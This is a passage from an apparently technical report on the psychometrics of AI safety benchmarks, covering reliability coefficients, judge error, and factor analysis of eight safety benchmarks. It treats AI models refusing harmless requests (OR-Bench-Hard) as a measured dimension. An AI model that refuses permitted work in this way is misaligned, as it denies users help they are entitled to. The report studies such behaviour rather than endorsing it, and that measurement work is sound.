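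Both assumptions in the derivation often fail. When items depend on the true score to different degrees but their errors are unrelated, alpha is lower than the reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) argue in *Part II* that such a lower bound is still useful for judging a test's quality. Positively correlated errors are more dangerous, because they can push alpha above the reliability. If a judge likes one AI model's style and marks all its answers leniently, the same error enters every item, and the formula counts it as agreement.

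Low alphas also need explaining. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, report alphas of 0.026 and 0.008 for two of their instrument's nine dimensions, "Hallucination Control" and "Complexity Handling". A language model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, reads single responses to decision scenarios and rates each response from 1 to 5 on six items per dimension. The instrument does not score AI models or measure risk. Both alphas come from a preliminary stage, before any revision of the items. (The preprint assigns them to a batch of 599 responses in one place and to a later batch of 300 in another.) Many records in the first batch had missing or extra ratings, and Doleh and colleagues attribute the near-zero values to that corruption. On 594 clean records the alphas were 0.527 and 0.538, which is still poor.

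The same clean records gave two other low alphas, for different reasons. "Tool Execution" had an alpha of 0.107 because almost every response scored near the maximum, which left little variance for the items to share. "Cognitive Load" had an alpha of −0.152. Alpha is negative when the covariances between items sum to less than zero, so its six items were negatively related on balance, and Doleh and colleagues concluded that they shared no coherent dimension. After seven rounds of revision, each checked on new responses, all nine alphas were between 0.770 and 0.922. An evaluator who finds a low alpha in a risk index should therefore check the data file and the spread of the scores before drawing conclusions about the construct.

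### High alpha with two unrelated constructs

Suppose an index has 20 items, ten on virology and ten on hacking. Items correlate at 0.5 within each block and at 0 across blocks, so a model's hacking results reveal nothing about its virology. For items with equal variances, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation *r̄*:

*α* = *kr̄*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*)

Of the 190 pairs of items, 90 lie within a block, so the mean correlation is *r̄* = 90 × 0.5/190 = 0.237. Alpha is then 20 × 0.237/(1 + 19 × 0.237) = 0.86, which most textbooks would call good.

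Alpha estimates reliability correctly here. The true variance of this total is 100 out of 110, a reliability of 0.91, so a repeat of the test would rank the models in almost the same order. But it is a mistake to infer from a repeatable total that the test measures a single construct. A model with all the virology skill and no hacking skill gets the same total as a model with the reverse, and both would score about the same on a repeat. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, lists this inference among the common misconceptions about alpha.

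Adding items can raise alpha even when they measure unrelated things. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, cites an example from Cortina with three independent dimensions and weak correlations of 0.30 between the items within each. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18. Safety benchmarks often have hundreds of items. With 400, an average correlation of 0.1 is enough for an alpha of 0.98, and near-duplicate items raise it further.

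A psychometrician would reply that alpha was never meant to count constructs and that better coefficients exist. McDonald's omega drops the assumption that all items reflect the true score equally. It uses the factor loadings instead, and for standardized items that reflect one latent variable it is

*ω* = (Σ*λ*ⱼ)² / ((Σ*λ*ⱼ)² + Σ(1 − *λ*ⱼ²)).

With loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, omega is 4.41/(4.41 + 1.51) = 0.745 and alpha is 0.740. The gap widens when the loadings are very uneven. With loadings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, omega is 0.57 and alpha is 0.49.

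Omega-hierarchical deals with the two blocks directly. It assumes a general factor that affects all items, plus a group factor for each block, and it counts only the general factor's share of the total variance:

*ω*ₕ = (sum of the general loadings)² / V(*X*)

The virology and hacking items all have loadings of 0 on the general factor, so omega-hierarchical is also 0. If items in different blocks instead correlate at 0.2, perhaps because more capable models do better at everything, alpha rises to 0.91. If the general factor affects both blocks equally, each general loading is √0.2 and omega-hierarchical is 80/150 = 0.53, which means that about half of the variance in the total comes from the general factor.

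This answers the objection to internal consistency in principle, but the answer depends on having the right factor solution. In this example, the correlations require only that a virology item's general loading times a hacking item's equals 0.2. The general factor might therefore explain everything that the virology items share and much less of what the hacking items share, with loadings of 0.71 and 0.28. That solution fits equally well but changes omega-hierarchical to 0.65. A third block of items would usually determine the loadings, provided the measurement model fits.

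A single-factor model often does not fit the items. At one stage of the revisions by Doleh and colleagues, the six "Content Quality" items had an alpha of 0.825, but a single-factor model fitted them poorly. When the model fits poorly, a reliability coefficient calculated from its loadings means little, even if it looks precise.

### Reliability belongs to a pool of AI models

Reliability is the share of score variance that is not due to error, so it changes with the spread of the models' scores even when the test and its errors stay the same. Suppose an index has an SD of 20 across a pool of old and new AI models, and an error variance of 20. Its reliability is 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. If the SD among frontier models alone is 10 and the error variance is still 20, reliability falls to 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. With an SD of 5, it would be 0.20.

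A release decision concerns the frontier pool, since the candidate is usually a new model compared with other recent ones. A developer who reports a reliability of 0.95 has mostly shown that the index can tell a 2023 model from a 2026 one. With an error variance of 20, the standard error of measurement is 4.47 points, so two models must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 4.47 ≈ 12.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. That is more than one standard deviation in the frontier pool, so most pairs of models there would be too close to separate.

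A total score is less reliable when the systems being compared are similar, an effect psychometricians call range restriction. It appears in benchmarks scored by language models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyzed about 350,000 judgments of the quality of chatbot answers. On a set of items chosen because they separate AI models well, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores across all the systems tested, but 1.9% among ten frontier models. The share fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench, while Arena-Hard kept most of its separating power, falling from 19.2% to 15.7%. Because these benchmarks measure helpfulness, the percentages do not carry over to risk indices, though range restriction affects those indices too.

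The same arithmetic is a problem for fixed standards such as "0.7 is acceptable". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a language model is not fit to act as a judge. But *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) argues that reliability also depends on how much the judged answers differ. In Zhu's simulation, a judge that errs on 4.72% of its verdicts has a KR-20 of 0.01 when the answers barely differ in quality and 0.68 when they differ widely.

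For a fixed cut score, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is more useful than the reliability coefficient because it doesn't depend on which other models were tested. Like the coefficient, though, the SEM is an average, and error on pass/fail items may be larger at some points of the scale than at others.

### Separating the sources of error

*E* lumps together everything that could have turned out differently: which items the evaluators wrote, which run they recorded, which judge scored the answers, and which prompt and agent scaffold they used. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.) Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance among these sources. For AI models, items and judges, the equation is

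score = mean + model + item + judge + (model × item) + (model × judge) + (item × judge) + rest.

The model × judge term, for example, is the extra credit that a particular judge gives a particular AI model. The evaluator estimates the variance of each term from a study in which several judges score all the answers, then calculates what the error would be with different numbers of items and judges.

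The kind of decision determines which terms count. In a ranking, a hard item or a strict judge affects all models equally and cancels out. Only interactions with the model remain, and with *n*ᵢ items and *n*ⱼ judges the relative error variance is

V(model × item)/*n*ᵢ + V(model × judge)/*n*ⱼ + V(rest)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ).

Errors shared by all models cancel when models are ranked, but not when their scores are compared with a fixed cut score. The absolute error variance therefore adds V(item)/*n*ᵢ, V(judge)/*n*ⱼ and V(item × judge)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) to the relative error variance. If the new judge is stricter than the one used when the developer set the cut score, every model's score shifts in the same direction, and no coefficient based on rankings will reveal the shift.

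The next table shows this calculation for invented variances of 100 for models, 300 for items, 45 for judges, 600 for model × item, 25 for model × judge, 0 for item × judge and 300 for the rest. The third column is the reliability of a ranking, 100/(100 + relative error variance).

| Design | Relative error variance | Reliability of a ranking | SEM against a fixed cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 items, 1 judge | 40.0 | 0.71 | 9.5 |
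| 600 items, 1 judge | 26.5 | 0.79 | 8.5 |
| 60 items, 3 judges | 20.0 | 0.83 | 6.3 |

Adding two judges raises reliability more than adding 540 items. With one judge, reliability cannot exceed 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80 however many items are used, because the model × judge term is not divided by the number of items. Anand estimated this ceiling for MT-Bench at 0.60 when the possible judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and at 0.80 when all were current. On matched material, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers also raised the ceiling, from 0.62 to 0.80.

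In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the sources of error in the average safety score when three language models judged 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall severity produced 43.8% of the error variance. Disagreement between judges over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of the grading prompt added 12.4%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Overall severity cancels out in a ranking, so the largest source of error matters mainly when the score is compared with a threshold.

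Alpha computed from a single judge's verdicts does not reveal the judge's errors. Zhu built 210 short science answers for which the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. Across the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 (alpha for binary items) was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. Independent errors at the same rate would have lowered it to about 0.47. But the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, and KR-20 does not distinguish that clustering from consistency.

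In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts again to 16 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve their models, using 500 pre-selected items for each. On the benchmark Do-Not-Answer, where a stable classifier judges the responses, the result changed between runs for a median of 2.8% of items per endpoint. On TruthfulQA, the median was 25%. Its judge measures how similar a response is to reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change of wording can turn a pass into a fail.

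When a quarter of verdicts change between runs, most of the changes average out in the total score. If a model passes an item with probability *p*, two runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of one run, so the variance per item is half the disagreement rate. For a mean over 500 items with independent errors, the standard error is √(0.25/2/500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For Do-Not-Answer it is 0.5 points. Unstable verdicts affect a short test, or any claim about a particular item, more than they affect the total score of a long test.

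Changes that affect many items at once don't average out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint's answers disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% predicted from resampling. The provider had apparently changed something behind the same model name. An evaluator can also miss run-to-run error altogether. In Anand's study, the relay service at first returned stored responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

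**Prompts and scaffolds.** Messing's figure of under 0.5% concerns the prompt given to the *judge*. The prompt given to the tested model can matter far more. Anand's 42 systems were 14 AI models in three prompt configurations each, and on MT-Bench the configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems. When Anand treated the AI model as the object of measurement, the single-judge ceiling fell from 0.60 to 0.40. On the items selected for separating systems, the configurations accounted for none of the variance between systems.

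Messing proposes also treating agent scaffolds as variants of the prompt, although the study's main demonstrations include no agents. For a risk index, the average over scaffolds may also be the wrong target, because malicious users will look for the scaffold that works best. A developer who tested three scaffolds might reasonably report the highest score and use the spread to judge how much a fourth could raise it.

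Adding judges and items makes a score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Anand used SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries rated by human experts, and went from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. That correlation stopped improving well before the ninth judge was added.

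## Factor analysis and the number of dimensions

A reliable total can still combine unrelated attributes, as the example of virology and hacking items showed. Unlike alpha, factor analysis estimates how many latent variables are needed to explain the correlations between the indicators. Analysts use several rules to choose that number, and these rules give different results on safety benchmarks.

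### The common factor model

With several latent variables, which analysts call factors, an AI model's standardized score on indicator *j* is

*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ₁*θ*₁ + *λ*ⱼ₂*θ*₂ + … + *e*ⱼ.

If the errors are unrelated to the factors and to each other, the correlations between the indicators must satisfy

*R* = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ.

*R* is the table of correlations between indicators. Λ holds the loadings, with a row for each indicator and a column for each factor, and Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged. Φ holds the correlations between the factors. Ψ has the indicators' unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An indicator's unique variance is the part of its variance that it shares with no other indicator, including chance error, and the rest is its communality. The analyst observes only *R* and has to estimate Λ, Φ and Ψ.

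Suppose an index combines nine benchmarks, three each on hacking, biology and chemistry. Each benchmark loads 0.8 on its own ability and 0 on the other two, and the abilities correlate at 0.7. Each benchmark then has a communality of 0.8² = 0.64 and a unique variance of 0.36. Two benchmarks on the same ability correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two on different abilities at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448. All 36 correlations are positive and fairly strong, so a reader of the correlation table could easily miss that three abilities produced it.

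People often use principal component analysis (PCA) for the same purpose, but a principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, including error. A factor accounts only for the variance the indicators share. PCA therefore breaks down *R*, while factor analysis breaks down *R* − Ψ. The difference is large when indicators are weakly related. If three indicators correlate at 0.3, the first component captures (1 + 2 × 0.3)/3 = 53% of their variance, but a single factor explains only 30%. Zhu (2026) chose factor analysis over PCA for this reason in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of capability benchmarks.

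### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, every indicator may load on every factor, and the analyst looks for groups in the estimated loadings. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst first specifies which indicators belong to which factor, fixes all other loadings at zero and checks whether the restricted model reproduces the correlations. Because a confirmatory model can fail, it is the better test of a claim such as "these ten tasks measure hacking".

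Stewart and colleagues used both exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis on HarmBench. They first compared the eigenvalues of the item correlations (explained below) with those of random pass/fail data. Several were clearly larger, which suggested more than one dimension. Exploratory models with two to ten dimensions then predicted held-out results about equally well, so this comparison did not settle the number of dimensions. A confirmatory model with one factor for each of HarmBench's three kinds of prompt (direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text) predicted better than any of the exploratory models, and it had fewer parameters than the two-dimensional one. But a confirmatory model with seven factors, one per type of harm, predicted just as well. Confirmatory analysis can only compare structures that researchers propose, and two of them may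 fit equally well.

An exploratory solution also isn't unique. The analyst can rotate the factors, which changes the loadings but not the implied correlations. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation allows them to correlate. In the example with nine benchmarks, an orthogonal rotation can give each benchmark a loading of about 0.71 on its own factor and 0.27 on each of the other two. A hacking benchmark then appears to measure some biology and some chemistry. An oblique rotation can recover the original loadings of 0.8 and 0, with factors that correlate at 0.7. Both solutions reproduce all 36 correlations exactly. For dangerous abilities, oblique rotation is the more sensible default, since general capability tends to raise all of them.

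### Rules for the number of factors

Most rules start from eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of a component is the amount of variance it captures, and each standardized indicator contributes 1 to the total variance. For the nine benchmarks, the eigenvalues of *R* are 4.97, 0.94, 0.94 and six of 0.36, which add up to 9.

The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single indicator. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the bend after which the line is nearly flat. In Horn's parallel analysis, the analyst generates many random datasets with the same numbers of rows and columns, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or the 95th percentile, of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. Analysts can compare the eigenvalues of *R*, as in PCA, or those of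 *R* − Ψ, which here are 4.61, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.

| Rule | Factors found in the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | 1 |
| Scree plot | 1 or 3, depending on which bend the analyst picks |
| Parallel analysis on *R* | 1 |
| Parallel analysis on *R* − Ψ | 3 |

The true number of factors is three. The Kaiser rule finds only one because the abilities overlap so much that the second and third eigenvalues are below 1. Parallel analysis on *R* also finds only one, because the second and third eigenvalues of nine random columns are usually a little above 1. Once the analyst removes the unique variances, the second and third eigenvalues from random data are well below 0.58, and parallel analysis retains all three factors.

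The Kaiser rule more often retains too many factors, because chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, simulated thousands of datasets with 20 indicators and three main factors. With communalities between 0.2 and 0.4, the Kaiser rule was never right and overestimated the number of factors by three to four on average. With communalities between 0.6 and 0.8, it was right about a tenth of the time. At these higher communalities, an automated version of the scree test was right in about 85% of cases if the factors were uncorrelated, but in only 2% if they correlated at 0.5. Parallel analysis on *R* with the 95th percentile was right in 92% to 98% of cases with high communalities.

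Parallel analysis has a good reputation, and *Risky Business*, a paper on survey data, reports that it beats the Kaiser rule and the scree test in one comparison after another. The simulations by Cosemans and colleagues add a serious qualification. With low communalities, its accuracy fell to between 3% and 11%. Whole benchmarks usually have high communalities, while single prompts often do not, so a count based on benchmark scores deserves more trust than one based on hundreds of separate items. (Exploratory graph analysis, which treats the indicators as a network and counts clusters, did better than the older rules in most of these conditions, though it was right only about two times in three at best when communalities were low.)

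### Two measures of fit that can contradict each other

Analysts also fit measurement models with one, two and three factors and compare how well they reproduce the correlations. The usual starting point is a chi-square statistic, χ², which grows with the gap between the observed correlations and those that the measurement model implies. If the measurement model is correct, χ² is about equal to its degrees of freedom (df), the number of correlations left over after estimating the parameters. Call the amount by which χ² exceeds df the misfit. For *n* AI models,

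RMSEA = √(misfit/(df × (*n* − 1))) and CFI = 1 − misfit/(misfit of a baseline model).

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures a factor model's misfit per degree of freedom. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much the factors reduce misfit relative to a baseline model that assumes no indicators are related. By convention, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95 indicate good fit.

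CFI and RMSEA can easily disagree. Suppose 134 AI models take eight strongly correlated benchmarks, and we fit a three-factor model, which has 7 degrees of freedom. If misfit (chi-square minus degrees of freedom) is 800 for the baseline and 24 for the three-factor model, CFI is 1 − 24/800 = 0.97, which looks excellent, but RMSEA is √(24/(7 × 133)) = 0.16, which looks very poor. CFI is high because it measures improvement over the baseline, which fits very badly here because it assumes the benchmarks are uncorrelated.

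*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted six structures to item results from six capability benchmarks, using more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its preferred structure had a good RMSEA of 0.05 but a CFI of only 0.80. If the fitted model and the baseline model, which assumes the items are unrelated, have about the same degrees of freedom, 1 − CFI is roughly the square of the ratio of their RMSEAs. The baseline must then have had an RMSEA of about 0.05/√0.20 = 0.11. Because single items correlate weakly, even the baseline has little misfit per degree of freedom. A good RMSEA is therefore weak evidence for a structure when the pool of items is large. Hardy and colleagues also point out that researchers calibrated the usual cutoffs for fit indices on samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 indicators.

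### Unidimensional enough

Few real tests have exactly one factor, so psychometricians often ask whether one factor is strong enough for the total to be useful. The usual tool is the bifactor model, which has the same general factor and group factors (here called specific factors) as omega-hierarchical:

*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ(general)*G* + *λ*ⱼ(specific)*S* + *e*ⱼ.

All of these factors are uncorrelated. Explained common variance (ECV) is the general factor's share of the variance that the indicators have in common:

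ECV = Σ*λ*ⱼ(general)² / (Σ*λ*ⱼ(general)² + Σ*λ*ⱼ(specific)²).

In the nine-benchmark example, a general loading of 0.669 and a specific loading of 0.438 reproduce every correlation. Their squares are 0.448 and 0.192, so the explained common variance (ECV) is 0.448/0.64 = 0.70. Omega-hierarchical, the general factor's share of the variance in the total score, is 36.3/44.7 = 0.81.

Health and personality researchers use several cutoffs for these numbers. As a rule of thumb, *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* accepts a total as essentially unidimensional if omega-hierarchical is at least 0.80 and ECV is at least 0.70. *The Bifactor Structure of the Emotion Expression Scale for Children* cites a rule that ECV and the share of correlations between measures in different groups should both exceed 0.70. That share is 27 of 36, or 0.75, in this example.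 *Validation of a general subjective well-being factor using Classical Test Theory* is stricter. It treats an ECV below 0.70 as a sign of several dimensions and requires more than 0.90 for a single dimension. The nine benchmarks meet the first standard, fall exactly on the ECV boundary of the second, and are well below the 0.90 required by the third.

An index can be "essentially unidimensional" and still hide differences that matter for a release decision. Here the total correlates at 0.86 with biology ability, so among AI models with the same total, the standard deviation of biology ability is still about half that of the whole pool. If the abilities are normally distributed, about one model in 40 is better at biology than its total suggests by at least one standard deviation of the whole pool. A school ranking pupils might accept that, but a developer who wants to catch the one model that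 can help with a pathogen probably shouldn't, and would do better to look at the biology score.

Bifactor models are useful because factors that look separate can be illusory. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* argues that near-duplicate items and similar wording can produce groups of items that analysts mistake for separate constructs. A bifactor model estimates the general and specific factors together, so it shows when a group explains little variance beyond the general factor.

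Critics object that bifactor models fit almost anything. For example, three correlated abilities, with no general factor, generated the scores on the nine benchmarks, yet the bifactor model fits the data perfectly. It can do so because it has 18 loadings, compared with nine loadings and three correlations in the model that generated the data. Good fit is therefore no evidence that a general factor causes the scores.

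Hardy and colleagues tested this flexibility by randomly shuffling the items between benchmarks, keeping the number in each benchmark the same, and fitting the models again. The more flexible structures still fit well even though the group labels were now meaningless. They take this as a sign that benchmark labels capture only part of what the items share, but they still prefer the bifactor model because it did best across a range of checks. But its advantage in prediction was small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its median score on held-out results was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for six unrelated factors and 0.87 for a general factor alone. An evaluator who reports a high ECV for a risk index should repeat the calculation with shuffled groups and also show that the general factor predicts something that the separate scores do not.

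### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest factor analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They collected responses from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks, then removed items without answers and items on which all the models got the same result, leaving 5,067 of 5,255 items. The factor analysis required a valid score from every model on every remaining item, which left 134 models. For each benchmark, they first estimated one ability score per model with an item response model (explained in a later section). They then ran the factor analysis on the resulting table of 134 models by eight benchmarks, using an oblique rotation.

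As a check, they also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the item results, which produced the last two columns of the table. BIC measures fit with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower is better. The final column shows how much each added dimension improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit.

| Factors | Variance explained | Reported fit | BIC, item level | Gain in held-out log-likelihood |
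|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 | 582,104 | – |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 | 570,869 | 14,718 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 | 573,025 | 6,794 |
| 4 | – | – | 582,976 | 2,286 |

One factor is clearly too few for AI risk indicators. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten widely used capability benchmarks across 156 language models, and parallel analysis retained no other factors.

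One factor is too few, but the criteria differ on how many are needed. CFI passes 0.95 only with three factors, and parallel analysis on the shared variance also gives three. Parallel analysis based on PCA gives two, as does BIC. RMSEA improves with each added factor but never reaches 0.06, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to the small number of indicators. They use the three-factor solution for description but treat "at least two factors" as the robust result.

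That caution seems right. They discount the PCA version because it tends to find too few factors, and the nine-benchmark example shows how that can happen. Cosemans and colleagues used that version because earlier studies had often found it more accurate, but their simulations had 20 indicators for three factors, and this study has eight indicators.

Four benchmarks define the first factor, "refusal strictness". HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which contain harmful requests, lie at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful and gives credit for answering them, lies at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form the second factor, "truthfulness", which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). AdvBench and a set of health prompts called Health-ORSC form the third, "contextual harm", which correlates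 with refusal strictness at 0.65.

Two of the three factors are thus weakly supported, because each depends on only two benchmarks. The correlation between two indicators determines the product of their loadings but not each loading. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, which could mean loadings of 0.76 and 0.76 or of 0.95 and 0.61. Only their correlations with the other benchmarks can help distinguish these possibilities. Removing either benchmark from the suite would also eliminate the factor.

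The factor names also fit loosely. Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet it helps define the "truthfulness" factor. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal too, but they belong to different factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarize the loadings and do not necessarily describe validated constructs.

### Adding up scores that point in opposite directions

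In factor analysis, a benchmark that runs against the others simply gets a negative loading. In a plain average, it cancels part of what the others measure. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are −0.77 and −0.67. The sum of three standardized scores has a variance of 3 plus twice the sum of the correlations between them, so the variance is

3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.90.

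Three uncorrelated benchmarks would give a variance of 3. If the evaluator reverses the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the two negative correlations become positive and the variance rises to 3 + 2 × 2.33 = 7.66. The AI models' composite scores are then much further apart, although their responses are the same.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the consequences by checking how well a short test reproduces the ranking on a full composite. They calibrated the items on three quarters of the AI models, scored the remaining quarter on 25 items chosen one at a time to suit each model, and correlated the resulting ranking with the composite ranking.

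| Composite | Mean correlation between its benchmarks | Recovery from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, as scored | 0.10 | 0.79 |

With 25 randomly chosen items, recovery of the eight-benchmark composite was 0.65. Correcting the sign of OR-Bench-Hard raised it to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the tested item-selection methods achieved over random choice.

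Reversing a benchmark changes the total being estimated as well as the items used to estimate it, so the 0.65 and the 0.82 are correlations with two different totals. The gain shows that the second total is easier to estimate from a few items, as one would expect of a more coherent sum. It doesn't show that the second total is a better measure of safety.

The right direction for scoring OR-Bench-Hard depends on what the index is for. If the index measures how readily a model refuses, OR-Bench-Hard has to be reversed, so that a model scores higher when it refuses harmless questions. If the index describes good behavior overall, the original direction is defensible, because developers want a model to refuse harmful requests *and* answer harmless ones. This second index is formative. Its parts conflict, so a short test will reproduce it poorly, and somebody has to decide how many unnecessary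 refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. An index of danger could leave OR-Bench-Hard out, because refusing harmless questions rarely makes a model more dangerous.

Other conflicts are easy to miss because no benchmark is obviously scored in reverse. AHB and TruthfulQA both give higher scores for behavior their designers consider safe, yet the models' abilities on them correlate at −0.56. An evaluator should check the sign of every correlation before averaging any scores.

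### One construct or one scoring method

Benchmarks can correlate because they measure the same attribute or because they use the same method. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described the classic test for distinguishing these causes, in which the investigator measures several attributes by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same attribute by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different attributes. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) states this criterion in terms of factors: "trait factors should be stronger than methods factors".

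Method factors are familiar from tests of people. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* describes studies of a psychological distress questionnaire that modeled separate factors for positively and negatively phrased items. For language models, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) counts prompt phrasing and conversation length among the methods that can distort a score. The scorer could also distort a score, and the eight safety benchmarks do not all use the same kind of scorer.

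| Factor | Benchmarks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | A trained classifier; a measure of similarity to reference answers |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

String matching checks a response for set phrases, such as an apology that usually opens a refusal. Suppose two AI models decline equally often, but one responds with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and the other changes the subject. A string matcher may count a refusal for the first and none for the second. This difference in style would affect scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC and make them correlate, regardless of how the models treat harm in context. These are the only two benchmarks in the suite that use string matching, and they make up the third factor.

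Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. It is this report's inference from their list of scorers, and the match could be a coincidence. If eight benchmarks fell at random into one group of four and two pairs, two particular benchmarks would form a pair one time in 14.

A rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison also suggests that the scorer influences the correlations. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal of harmful requests but use different scorers. If the benchmarks within each factor have equal loadings, AdvBench's loading is √0.58 = 0.76 and HarmBench's is √0.89 = 0.94. With a correlation of 0.65 between the factors, the two benchmarks should correlate at a little under 0.5. AdvBench and Health-ORSC have different purposes but use the same scorer, and they correlate at 0.58. Sharing a scorer therefore seems to matter at least as much as sharing a purpose,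 although the gap is small and the loadings may not be equal.

However, models that score high on the refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share this trade-off. They take this as a reason to treat contextual harm as a distinct ability. It might be, but a scorer that is sensitive to the wording of refusals could also obscure the trade-off.

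Analysts can add method factors to a measurement model to separate the effects of the scoring method from the construct, but *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) notes that standard models of this kind need at least two indicators for each factor. Here, the two indicators of contextual harm are also the only two that use string matching. A factor for the construct and a factor for the method would therefore have the same members, and no analysis of the correlations among these scores could separate them.

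To test whether the third factor reflects contextual harm or string matching, a language model could rescore the existing responses to AdvBench and Health-ORSC, about 96,000 across the 134 AI models. If AdvBench then loaded with HarmBench on the refusal factor, the third factor would have been largely a product of string matching. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still loaded together, the contextual harm interpretation would have passed a serious test.

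This objection applies much less to the finding that one factor is not enough. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both use language models as judges, yet they correlate negatively. AHB and TruthfulQA use different scorers and also correlate negatively. A shared scorer can make unrelated benchmarks look alike, but it is hard to see how the choice of scorer could produce these negative correlations if all eight benchmarks measured a single safety attribute.

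## What pass/fail scoring does to correlations

Factor analysis works from correlations, and an ordinary correlation between two pass/fail items depends on how hard the items are as well as on how closely they are related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided most of this problem by estimating a score for each model on each benchmark and correlating those scores. But an evaluator who wants to know whether twenty hacking tasks measure one skill has to analyze the tasks themselves, and differences in their difficulty can easily make one factor look like several.

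### The ceiling on φ

Suppose ten AI models differ only in one skill. All but the weakest pass an easy item, and only the strongest passes a hard one. Both items are consistent with the same ordering of the models, since no model passes the hard item and fails the easy one.

| Number of AI models | Fail the easy item | Pass the easy item |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the hard item | 0 | 1 |
| Fail the hard item | 1 | 8 |

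Statisticians call the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two pass/fail items φ. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates and *p*₁₂ is the share of models that pass both items,

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

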